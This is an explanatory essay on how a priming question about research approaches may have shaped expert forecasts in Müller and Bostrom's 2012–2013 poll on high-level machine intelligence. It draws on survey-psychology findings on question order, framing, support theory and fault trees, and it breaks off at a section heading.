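# Priming respondents before asking when machine intelligence will arrive, and whether it improves forecasts

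## Asking experts when machine intelligence will arrive, and what priming means in a survey

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of estimates for when machines will match human abilities. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, asked sixty-seven computer scientists how many years remained before computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Later surveys have reached thousands of respondents, but experts still cannot look the answer up, and their answers depend partly on how the question is asked and what came before it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an overview for the research organization RAND, estimate that framing alone can shift the forecast dates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

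Some survey designers try to make use of this sensitivity by asking respondents what machine intelligence would require before asking when it will arrive. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a 2012–2013 poll in which they asked about research approaches before dates, to "prime" respondents and improve the quality of their predictions. This adds one question to the survey. Judging whether it works requires some background on surveys and forecasts.

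### How a timing survey works

Experts disagree about what intelligence is, so surveys that ask when machine intelligence will arrive usually define it by what the machine would be able to do. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human." AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed published AI researchers several times, uses the same term for a much more demanding milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's 2023 survey, in which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." A machine as good as the average nurse, driver and accountant could meet much of Müller and Bostrom's definition and still fall far short of AI Impacts' definition. AI Impacts also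 asks some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Both HLMI questions include an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the answers leave out the chance that a war or a collapse stops the work. AI Impacts also tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

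Few people have a single date in mind for the arrival of machine intelligence, so survey designers ask for several points on a curve of probability over time. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance of reaching the milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years in AI Impacts' surveys.

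Finally, the designers must reduce hundreds of answers to one figure, and the choice of figure matters more than newspaper reports tend to suggest. Suppose five experts give 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2300 as the year by which they see a 50% chance of some milestone. The median, or middle answer, is 2040. The mean is 2093, which is later than four of the five answers. If the last expert changes 2300 to 2100, the mean falls by forty years to 2053, while the median stays the same. If a sixth expert joins the original five and answers "never", the median becomes 2050, because "never" counts as later than any date, but the mean can no longer be calculated.

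The poll by Müller and Bostrom shows the same pattern in real data. For a 50% chance of HLMI as they define it, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers pulled the mean later. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of the averages. Only 4.1% of respondents answered "never" for the 50% year, but 16.5% did for the 90% year, so the averages for the 90% year exclude the strongest doubters.

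For the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues summarized the answers differently. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, that year was 2047. Sarma and colleagues loosely call this a median, but it can differ from the median of the years in which each respondent's own curve reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 35%, the average is 55%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% before 2050, although two of the three would name a later year. A change in question order could therefore shift one summary figure and leave another unchanged.

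### What a priming question is, and what it is not

A priming question comes before the timing question and is meant to make respondents think about what the milestone involves. It does not change the wording of the timing question or give respondents a date to copy. To measure its effect, a survey designer needs a control group of randomly chosen respondents who get the timing question without the priming question. The effect of priming is the difference between the two groups' answers.

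Priming is related to framing and anchoring. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded, when what it asks stays the same. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's standard demonstration, people imagine a disease that will probably kill 600. Most choose a program that will certainly save 200 over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same program is described as one under which 400 will die, the preference shifts toward the gamble. Anchoring occurs when a number people have seen influences their later estimates. For example, people who have just read a figure that is far too low for the height of Mount Everest guess lower than people who have read one that is far too high. If a priming question included a year, it would also anchor respondents, and the survey designer could not tell afterwards which effect had changed the answers.

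Social priming is the most awkward of the related concepts, because it shares the name and has a poor reputation. It is the idea that incidental exposure to subtle cues changes what people then think and do. In one well-known experiment, participants primed with the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than those primed with "soccer hooligans". *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat such findings with methods close to the original. Only 17% produced a significant effect in the original direction, all of them by teams that included an author of the original study. The 52 attempts by independent teams produced none, and their average effect was practically zero.

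Priming questions have little in common with social priming experiments, so this record is a weak reason to dismiss them. The participant in a social priming experiment barely notices the cue, which often has no logical connection with the behavior it is supposed to change. A survey respondent, by contrast, reads the priming question and works out an answer before seeing a second question on the same subject.

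In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated experiments on question order, framing, anchoring and two kinds of social priming, all in the same session, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation, so the effects can be compared directly.

| Effect | What differed between the groups | Cohen's *d* |
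|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four estimates) | A number far too high or far too low | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Framing | Lives saved or lives lost | 0.60 |
| Question order | Which of two related questions came first | 0.30 |
| Flag priming | A US flag in the photographs, or none | 0.03 |
| Currency priming | A faint picture of banknotes behind the text, or a blur | −0.02 |

The question-order effect replicated but social priming did not, even though the participants and software were the same. These results don't show whether any particular priming question has an effect, which would need its own test, but they do give an idea of how large that test should be. The question-order effect was clear in the pooled data but reached statistical significance in only 36% of the separate samples, many of which had about a hundred people. Müller and Bostrom had 170 responses. If they had split them into two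 groups of 85, they would have had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

### Why earlier questions change later answers

Survey researchers long assumed that respondents already have opinions and report them by looking inward, so that wrong answers come mainly from people who don't want to tell the truth. Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, describe how this view failed. It could not explain well why seemingly harmless changes, such as swapping two questions, could alter the results a great deal, since changing the order doesn't make respondents less honest.

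Part of the explanation is that many respondents build an answer on the spot. About 30% of a representative sample will give an opinion on an issue the researchers made up, and those people cannot be recalling a view they already held. Answers built this way depend heavily on what is in mind at the time. When researchers asked what matters most in preparing children for life, 61.5% picked "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave a similar answer when there was no list. An AI researcher who has plenty of relevant knowledge but has never worked out a date for HLMI is in a similar position.

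Respondents also treat a questionnaire as a conversation. They assume that the writer had a reason for each question, and they use earlier questions to interpret later ones. Strack and Schwarz cite an experiment in which German students gave their opinion of an "educational contribution" that did not exist. Students who had first estimated tuition fees in the United States assumed that they would have to pay the contribution. Those who had first estimated how much the Swedish government pays its students assumed that they would receive it, and they liked the plan better.

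People also avoid repeating themselves in ordinary conversation. Someone who has just answered "How is your wife?" will probably leave her out of the answer to "And how is your family?" This makes the effect of a priming question harder to predict. Respondents may give more weight to what an earlier question brought to mind, or they may set it aside because they have already dealt with it. General theory gives good reason to expect that question order will matter, but much less guidance on the direction of the effect.

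In the classic question-order experiment, from 1948, 37 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news home. Among those who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73 percent agreed. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) recounts the experiment and attributes the gap to a norm of evenhandedness. People who have claimed a right for their own side find it hard to refuse it to the other. The effect was considerably smaller when researchers repeated the experiment in 1980. Klein and colleagues found it again with North Korea in place of Russia, and the question-order result in the table is from their study.

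Stark and colleagues retested two other order effects between 2013 and 2015, with 25,640 respondents in twelve countries. One came from a 1979 survey in which 60.7% of Americans supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48.1% did after first being asked about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. The retest found the same drop in every country except Japan. It appeared even in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people found the two reasons equally good and the usual explanations therefore imply no drop. Researchers are more confident that question order matters than they are about why.

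The order of the questions hardly affected the ranking of the countries, with correlations between the two versions ranging from .91 to .99. A researcher who wants to know whether Swedes are more permissive than Canadians can therefore tolerate an order effect. It is a bigger problem in a timing survey, because people read the survey for the date itself, which an order effect can shift.

### What makes a forecast good

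The 37 and 73 percent of Americans who favored admitting Communist reporters were answering differently prepared questions, and neither figure is the correct one. Forecasts, by contrast, can eventually be checked against what happens, and we can then ask which version of a questionnaire produced more accurate ones.

Forecasts can be better in several ways. They are more accurate when they are closer to what happened, and better calibrated when the stated probabilities more closely match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. A good forecaster can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is a separate skill. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

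The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* a stated probability and *o* its outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, and all but the last happen. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.15. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Most of the penalty comes from the event that happened despite being given a 30% chance. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

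The same arithmetic works for answers to a timing question, since an expert whose 50% year is 2040 has in effect given a 50% chance that the milestone will be reached by then. But there are too few outcomes to check these answers against. A milestone such as HLMI, in either sense, arrives at most once, and one event cannot show whether anybody is calibrated. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Narrower milestones help because they resolve sooner and there are more of them. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts for when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert named 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in past forecasting) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. These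 forecasts are too far apart to all be close, and it will be possible to check them soon.

Priming can change experts' forecasts without making them more accurate. Researchers can quickly test whether it changes them by randomly assigning a large enough sample of experts to be primed or not. If experts who first reflect on what HLMI requires give a median of 2060, and the control group gives 2045, priming has moved the forecast by fifteen years. If HLMI arrives in 2050, the primed forecast is off by ten years and the control forecast by only five, so priming has made the forecast worse even if the experts thought carefully.

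## The Müller and Bostrom poll: a question about research approaches before the question about dates

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom, both at the University of Oxford, invited about 550 people to fill in an online questionnaire on the future of AI. Bostrom planned to use the results in his book *Superintelligence*. They kept the questionnaire short to get a high response rate, and the invitation said it would take "a few minutes". It had four questions about machine intelligence, starting with the priming question, as well as three about the respondent and a box for comments.

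### The questions in order

The form opened with a definition of HLMI in terms of "most human professions". Müller and Bostrom avoided existing terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because these would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps. They also avoided the term "human-level" intelligence because it tended to provoke resistance.

The definition still left room for different readings. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people do. PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, has a collection of the respondents' remarks on its website, titled *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify, since the target might then already have been reached.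 Two people could therefore think hard about what HLMI involves and still have quite different machines in mind.

Question 1 asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options. Fourteen were fields, techniques or resources, such as cognitive science, logic-based systems, faster hardware or whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). Two were for other methods, one for those known to at least one investigator and one for those completely unknown. The last option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

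Question 2 asked about timing, in the fixed-probabilities format. Questions 3 and 4 asked how soon far more capable machines would follow and whether the overall effect on humanity would be good or bad.

Müller and Bostrom give two purposes for question 1. They hoped that priming respondents would improve the predictions, and they wanted to see whether the dates people gave were related to the research approaches they favored. For example, people who think a machine needs a body to become intelligent might expect HLMI later than average. Only the priming requires question 1 to come before the question about dates.

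Müller and Bostrom cite no earlier experiment showing that such a question improves predictions. They also call the list "an eclectic mix" and say that the particular options don't matter much. That makes sense if any reflection is supposed to help. But the list was the only material the form gave respondents to reflect on, so if the question did influence them, the options probably mattered.

### Who answered, and what they said

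Müller and Bostrom approached four groups, whose answers to the timing question were as follows.

| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI: participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
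| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100: the most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance largely reflects the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the poll because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI, and the largest group came from a specialty whose members tend to expect HLMI early.

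Some of the strongest skeptics may also be missing from the poll. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the PT-AI conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to rule this out.

On research approaches, 47.9% of respondents ticked cognitive science, the most popular choice. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental functions in one system) and algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks followed with 39.6%, then faster hardware with 37.3% and large-scale datasets with 35.5%. Only 4.1% ticked robotics and 2.6% Bayesian nets. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the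 AGI group and nobody in the TOP100 group ticked.

Neural networks trained on very large datasets with fast hardware have since produced most of the progress in AI, yet each of these three was ticked by fewer than four in ten respondents. In 2012 many experts put other approaches first. Reflecting on what HLMI requires is of limited help if experts are wrong about the requirements.

### Why the missing correlation is not a test of priming

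Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. This roughly answers the question behind their second purpose, since knowing which approaches a respondent favored didn't help much in guessing the date. It doesn't show that question 1 had no influence on question 2, because the correlation only compares people who ticked different boxes, and all of them had been asked question 1.

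Suppose two respondents tick embodied systems and give 2040 and 2060 as their 50% years, and two others tick large-scale datasets and give the same years. The average is 2050 for both approaches, so approach and date are uncorrelated. Now suppose question 1 had made all four add ten years. Without it, they would have answered 2030 and 2050, the average would have been 2040 for both approaches, and there would still be no correlation. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show whether priming moved everybody's dates later, earlier or not at all.

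A strong correlation wouldn't have shown that priming worked either. Someone who has long believed that intelligent machines need bodies may also have long believed that HLMI is far away, in which case the poll would have recorded both opinions without changing either.

If priming works by making people reason from their favored approach to a date, approaches and dates ought to be connected, but this poll could easily have missed the connection. The percentages for the 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, which blurs any contrast between approaches. Only about seven people ticked robotics. Müller and Bostrom also don't report the correlations or say how large one had to be to count as relevant. And a respondent might use question 1 to form a general sense of how hard the problem is, which could change the date without tying it to any one approach.

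### What the design could and could not do

The main weakness is that every respondent got the priming question, so there was no control group. Müller and Bostrom could have asked a random half of the respondents about approaches before the dates and the other half afterwards. They could then have tested for a priming effect and still compared approaches with dates across all respondents. However, 170 replies would have been too few to detect a small effect reliably.

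They also couldn't be sure that respondents answered in the intended order, because all the questions were on a single web page with one "submit" button. A respondent could read the timing question first, settle on a year and then go back to the list of approaches. Most people probably worked from top to bottom, but even they could see the later questions before answering the first. A form that put question 1 on its own page and showed the timing question only after an answer would have avoided this with almost no extra work.

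It is also unclear how much the list made respondents think. Ticking boxes takes less effort than explaining what a machine would need to learn before it could replace a nurse or an accountant. The questionnaire takes a few minutes, so respondents probably spent well under a minute on question 1. It asked for the approaches that might contribute *the most*, yet respondents ticked almost five on average, which suggests that many marked whatever looked plausible.

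The answers contain a more direct sign of this. About 30 people (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in question 1. Anyone who meant that literally should have answered "never" to question 2, on timing, but only seven respondents did so for the 50% year and only two for the 10% year. So at least 23 of the people who had ruled out every method did not carry that answer over to question 2, and either gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI or left the question blank. Some may have understood the option to mean that no *single* method would be enough. Others may have wanted to express doubt and had no milder option. Tom Ziemke, one of the respondents, complained in the comments published by PT-AI that question 1 needed an option for people who doubt that the aim will ever be achieved.

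A minute spent on a list of research approaches may have added little for the AGI group, who had spent several days at conferences on artificial general intelligence about ten days before the invitation reached them. The PT-AI group answered more than a year after their conference, and the Greek association's members and the most-cited authors had no such event in common. If priming had an effect, it could well have differed between groups, and the overall median would not show the difference.

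The list also directs attention to one side of the problem. Sixteen of the 17 options might help to produce HLMI, and only one expresses doubt. None names an obstacle, such as a machine's lack of common sense or the difficulty of getting separate skills to work together. A list of routes to success might make HLMI seem closer and lead respondents to give earlier dates, while a list of obstacles might do the opposite. Some respondents had obstacles in mind. Benjamin Kuipers wrote in the comments that "unknown unknowns" were the most important factor in judging when HLMI would arrive. He compared the situation with the plan to mechanize mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that formal systems have basic limits. The closest option is "Other method(s) currently completely unknown", which 32.5% ticked, but ticking it still means expecting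 an unknown method to help.

Finally, the purpose of the priming question fits awkwardly with the purpose of the poll. At the end of their paper, Müller and Bostrom stress that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, "not to get well-founded predictions". Changing experts' answers makes sense if the aim is to get better predictions, but it introduces error if the aim is to record what they already think. The two statements can be reconciled if "quality" means that respondents give a considered opinion rather than the first year that comes to mind. It is sensible for a poll to seek considered opinions, though they are not necessarily accurate.

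### Earlier polls that did not ask about approaches first

The poll had no control group, but one can try to compare it with earlier polls. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report an informal poll at a conference in January 2011. Their form put the timing question first, in nearly the same format. The closest question to one about approaches came fifth, and was about how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain. The 35 respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than in the poll with the priming question.

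The other comparison is with a 2009 survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, describe it as assessing expert opinion on when AI would reach several milestones. One was passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a human. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median year for a 50% chance of this was 2040. The survey also covered technical approaches, and most participants favored designs that combined several. Published descriptions list the timing questions first but don't give the order on the form.

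| Poll | Milestone | Question about approaches | Median years for 10%, 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | Before the dates | 2022, 2040, 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | After the dates | 2028, 2050, 2150 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Passing the Turing test | Listed after the dates | 2020, 2040, 2075 |

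The polls differ in much more than the order of their questions, so comparing their dates doesn't establish what effect the priming question had. Comparing the first two rows would suggest that it brought the 50% date forward by ten years, while comparing the first and third would suggest that it made no difference.

The surveys are hard to compare in large part because they used different milestones. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is harder than doing *most* professions as well as a *typical* person, the milestone in the 2012–2013 poll, so it should come later in a forecast. The Turing test is another milestone, and some participants in the 2009 survey asked which version was meant. The organizers told them to think of a one-hour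 conversation rather than a five-minute one. In the same survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing a third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Depending on which milestone is compared with the 2012–2013 poll, priming could therefore appear to have delayed the date by ten years or brought it forward by five.

The respondents differed too. In the 2012–2013 poll, everyone got the same definition and the same priming question, yet the group medians for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2050. That range is as large as the gap between this poll and the 2011 poll. The Greek association and the most-cited authors both gave 2050, the same answer Sandberg and Bostrom got in 2011 without priming. The 2011 sample was small, and the middle half of its answers for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, so a slightly different set of attendees could have moved the median by several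 years. Sandberg and Bostrom called their poll informal and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

The 2009 survey also shows that a priming question is only one way to get people to think. Seth Baum adapted the questionnaire from earlier formal interviews with experts, including one on how aerosols affect the climate (Baum 2010, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*). Participants answered standard questions and then follow-up questions tailored to each of them. They may well have thought harder than people who had a few minutes to tick boxes.

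Older polls are even less comparable. Müller and Bostrom obtained results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41% of 123 answers said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That is ten times the share of "never" answers for the 50% year in their own poll. The conference question set a far stricter standard and went to different people, so the difference can't be attributed to the priming question. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, respondents were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Michie also asked what brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence, which comes close to a question about approaches, but he did not report the order of the questions.

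Unlike the later poll, the 2011 poll included a question that could soon be checked. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. A single result is weak evidence of anyone's skill, but a set of such questions, put to primed and unprimed respondents, could have shown within months whether priming improved short-term forecasts.

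### Respondents' comments and later surveys

Müller and Bostrom promised to put the anonymized raw data online. An earlier version of the results page on PT-AI's website gave totals for each approach and dates for each group, but no individual answers. The current version has only a heading and a reference to the paper. Individual answers could show whether people who ticked more approaches gave earlier dates, but not whether ticking the boxes caused the earlier dates, because optimists may see more approaches as promising.

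The comments reveal more about how respondents experienced the form, and none of them describes changing a date because of question 1. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote, "The questions invite us not to think carefully." He was mainly complaining about other parts of the form, such as the assumption that HLMI would have a single overall impact on humanity, but the priming question was meant to have nearly the opposite effect. Rolf Pfeifer found it extremely hard to get beyond "mere guessing". One anonymous respondent said the timing question was harder to answer because of recent work by Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the record of past AI predictions.

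Another respondent suggested a priming question that might have been better. This person wanted to describe the most probable scenario for reaching HLMI, with the approaches and major breakthroughs placed along a timeline, instead of ticking approaches and then giving dates. That would have forced respondents to connect the two questions, but it would also have made the form much longer.

Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories reasoned similarly in the comment box, arguing that scientists already understood the basic algorithms of more than half of the brain regions involved in high-level cognition. Yamakawa expected them to work out the rest between 2015 and 2019, and concluded that HLMI would arrive between 2017 and 2025. The priming question was meant to encourage this kind of reasoning, although nothing suggests that it prompted Yamakawa's comment. The period ended without a machine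 that could do most human professions. A single comment can't show that such reasoning usually fails, but this one shows that a detailed account of what is involved can lead to a precise but mistaken date.

Müller and Bostrom hoped for a later study that would repeat "this exact questionnaire", and in July 2014 they opened a version to the general public. Repeating it exactly helps track how opinion changes, but could not show the effect of priming, because it would again prime every respondent.

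The best-known later surveys kept the timing question and dropped the question about approaches. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used a question "much like Müller and Bostrom's", with a refined definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *some survey results* gives 2057 as the median year for a 50% chance on this question, later than the 2035 to 2050 of earlier surveys. The 17-year difference from the 2040 of the 2012–2013 poll is not clear evidence that removing the priming question made forecasts later, because AI Impacts' definition of HLMI is far more demanding and its respondents were machine learning researchers rather than a mixture that included philosophers and AGI enthusiasts. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts acknowledged that many questions involve substantial uncertainty and asked respondents simply to give their "current best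 guesses".

Some accounts of the poll also omit the priming question. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the definition, the groups and the dates, but doesn't mention that respondents first answered a question about research approaches. Readers who see the 2040 figure there can't tell that it came from a primed sample.

Critics have concentrated on other issues. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking AI researchers for predictions at all, because they think forecasting questions hide uncertainty and disagreement among scientists. They cite as a better model a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This question is also about research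 approaches, but the answer is of interest in itself rather than a way to prepare respondents to estimate a date.

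## How thinking about what is involved can move a forecast

Müller and Bostrom hoped that a question about research approaches would improve the dates that followed it, but they didn't say how it would change them. Psychologists have studied several ways it might, by having people imagine an event, read a list of its parts or see a few examples before estimating how likely it was or how long it would take. The events were everyday matters such as elections, illnesses and cars that would not start, none of them decades away. The results are therefore a better guide to which way a priming question would shift a date than to how far. Finding out whether the shifted dates are more accurate requires comparing forecasts with what happened.

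### Imagining the outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined one of the two candidates winning and then predicted the result. Carroll (1978) reports in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* that students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely when it is easy to picture or recall. Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

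If both groups in an experiment imagined something, comparing them can't show how far either moved from what it would have predicted unprompted. Other experiments included a group that wasn't given the task. Hirt and Markman (1995) report in *Multiple Explanation* that these experiments consistently found that people who imagine or explain an outcome think it more likely than people who do neither.

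Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed a reason for the effect. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it does. That assumption changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it, which makes the alternatives seem less likely. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

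The first question in the 2012–2013 poll, about which approaches might contribute most to HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it, was arguably a task of this kind. To answer it, respondents had to suppose that somebody builds HLMI and work out how. This should raise the probability they give to HLMI by any given year, and so make their forecast dates earlier. Asking them to suppose that the effort had failed, and to explain why, should make the dates later.

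There are two reasons to expect a modest effect. First, the timing question itself makes respondents think about HLMI arriving, so a control group would get part of the same treatment. Second, the imagination effect may be weaker when a survey asks for a year than when it asks for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, which is a yes-or-no outcome, but they did not predict a different season record, which is a quantity, like a date. One football experiment is weak evidence, though.

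### Naming the parts of an event

Respondents who think about what HLMI involves usually also break it into parts. The best-known theory of how this affects probabilities is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. Its starting point is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support value s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. When exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

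P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's other rule concerns unpacking. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with homicide, which is either homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger. Spelling out the two cases adds nothing to the meaning, but it usually adds support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes known ones more prominent. If H is the event and H₁ and H₂ are its parts, the rule is:

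s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Suppose an expert assigns support of 4 to "HLMI arrives by 2050" and 6 to "HLMI does not arrive by 2050", so the judged probability of arrival is 4/10, or 40%. If a priming question lists ways in which HLMI might arrive, and support for arrival rises to 6, the probability becomes 6/12, or 50%. If the question instead lists reasons why HLMI might not arrive, and support for non-arrival rises from 6 to 9, the probability falls to 4/13, or 31%. The expert has learned nothing about AI in either case. These support values are invented, but it follows from the theory that unpacking arrival brings the forecast date forward and unpacking non-arrival pushes it back.

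Professional knowledge doesn't remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half judged the probability of gastroenteritis, one other diagnosis and "none of the above". The others judged a list that also included three more diagnoses. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities. The second group put the probability of gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first.

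Another of their experiments resembles a timing question because the possibilities were periods of time. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four prognoses. The average was 14% for death in the hospital, 26% for death after discharge but within a year, 55% for survival of between one and ten years, and 69% for survival beyond ten years. These averages add up to 164%, though only one of the outcomes could happen. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. People gave too much weight to whatever the question spelled out. A question about the chance of HLMI by 2050 has only two possible outcomes, so on its own it should cause little distortion of this kind. But a list placed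 before it can describe one outcome in detail and leave the other vague.

### What a list leaves out

An older experiment tested how people judge possibilities that are missing from a list. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that fails to start, a study they also describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). One group of students saw six branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Other groups saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

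Students who saw a shortened tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". In one version, this would have raised that branch from 7.8% to 46.8% of failures, but the students' estimate only doubled. They assigned most of the difference to the causes they could still see. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

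In a timing survey, a long list of obstacles should therefore produce later dates than a short one, even if both end with "other obstacles". Respondents who see the short list could add the missing obstacles themselves, but the mechanics' answers suggest that many would not. The option for completely unknown methods in the 2012–2013 poll was a catch-all like "all other problems", and it is easy to underrate because it gives respondents nothing specific to think about.

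People may also have sensible reasons for trusting a list. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations of the result: that missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which causes belong under "other", and that they find the list credible and assume it includes what matters. The third explanation would be a particular concern in an expert survey, because respondents have reason to think the researchers who wrote it know the subject.

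Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that describing the branches more fully had only a small effect, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. By the same logic, a survey designer who listed "neural networks" as three separate techniques and "robotics" as one would make neural networks seem more important, probably without meaning to.

### When naming the parts lowers the estimate

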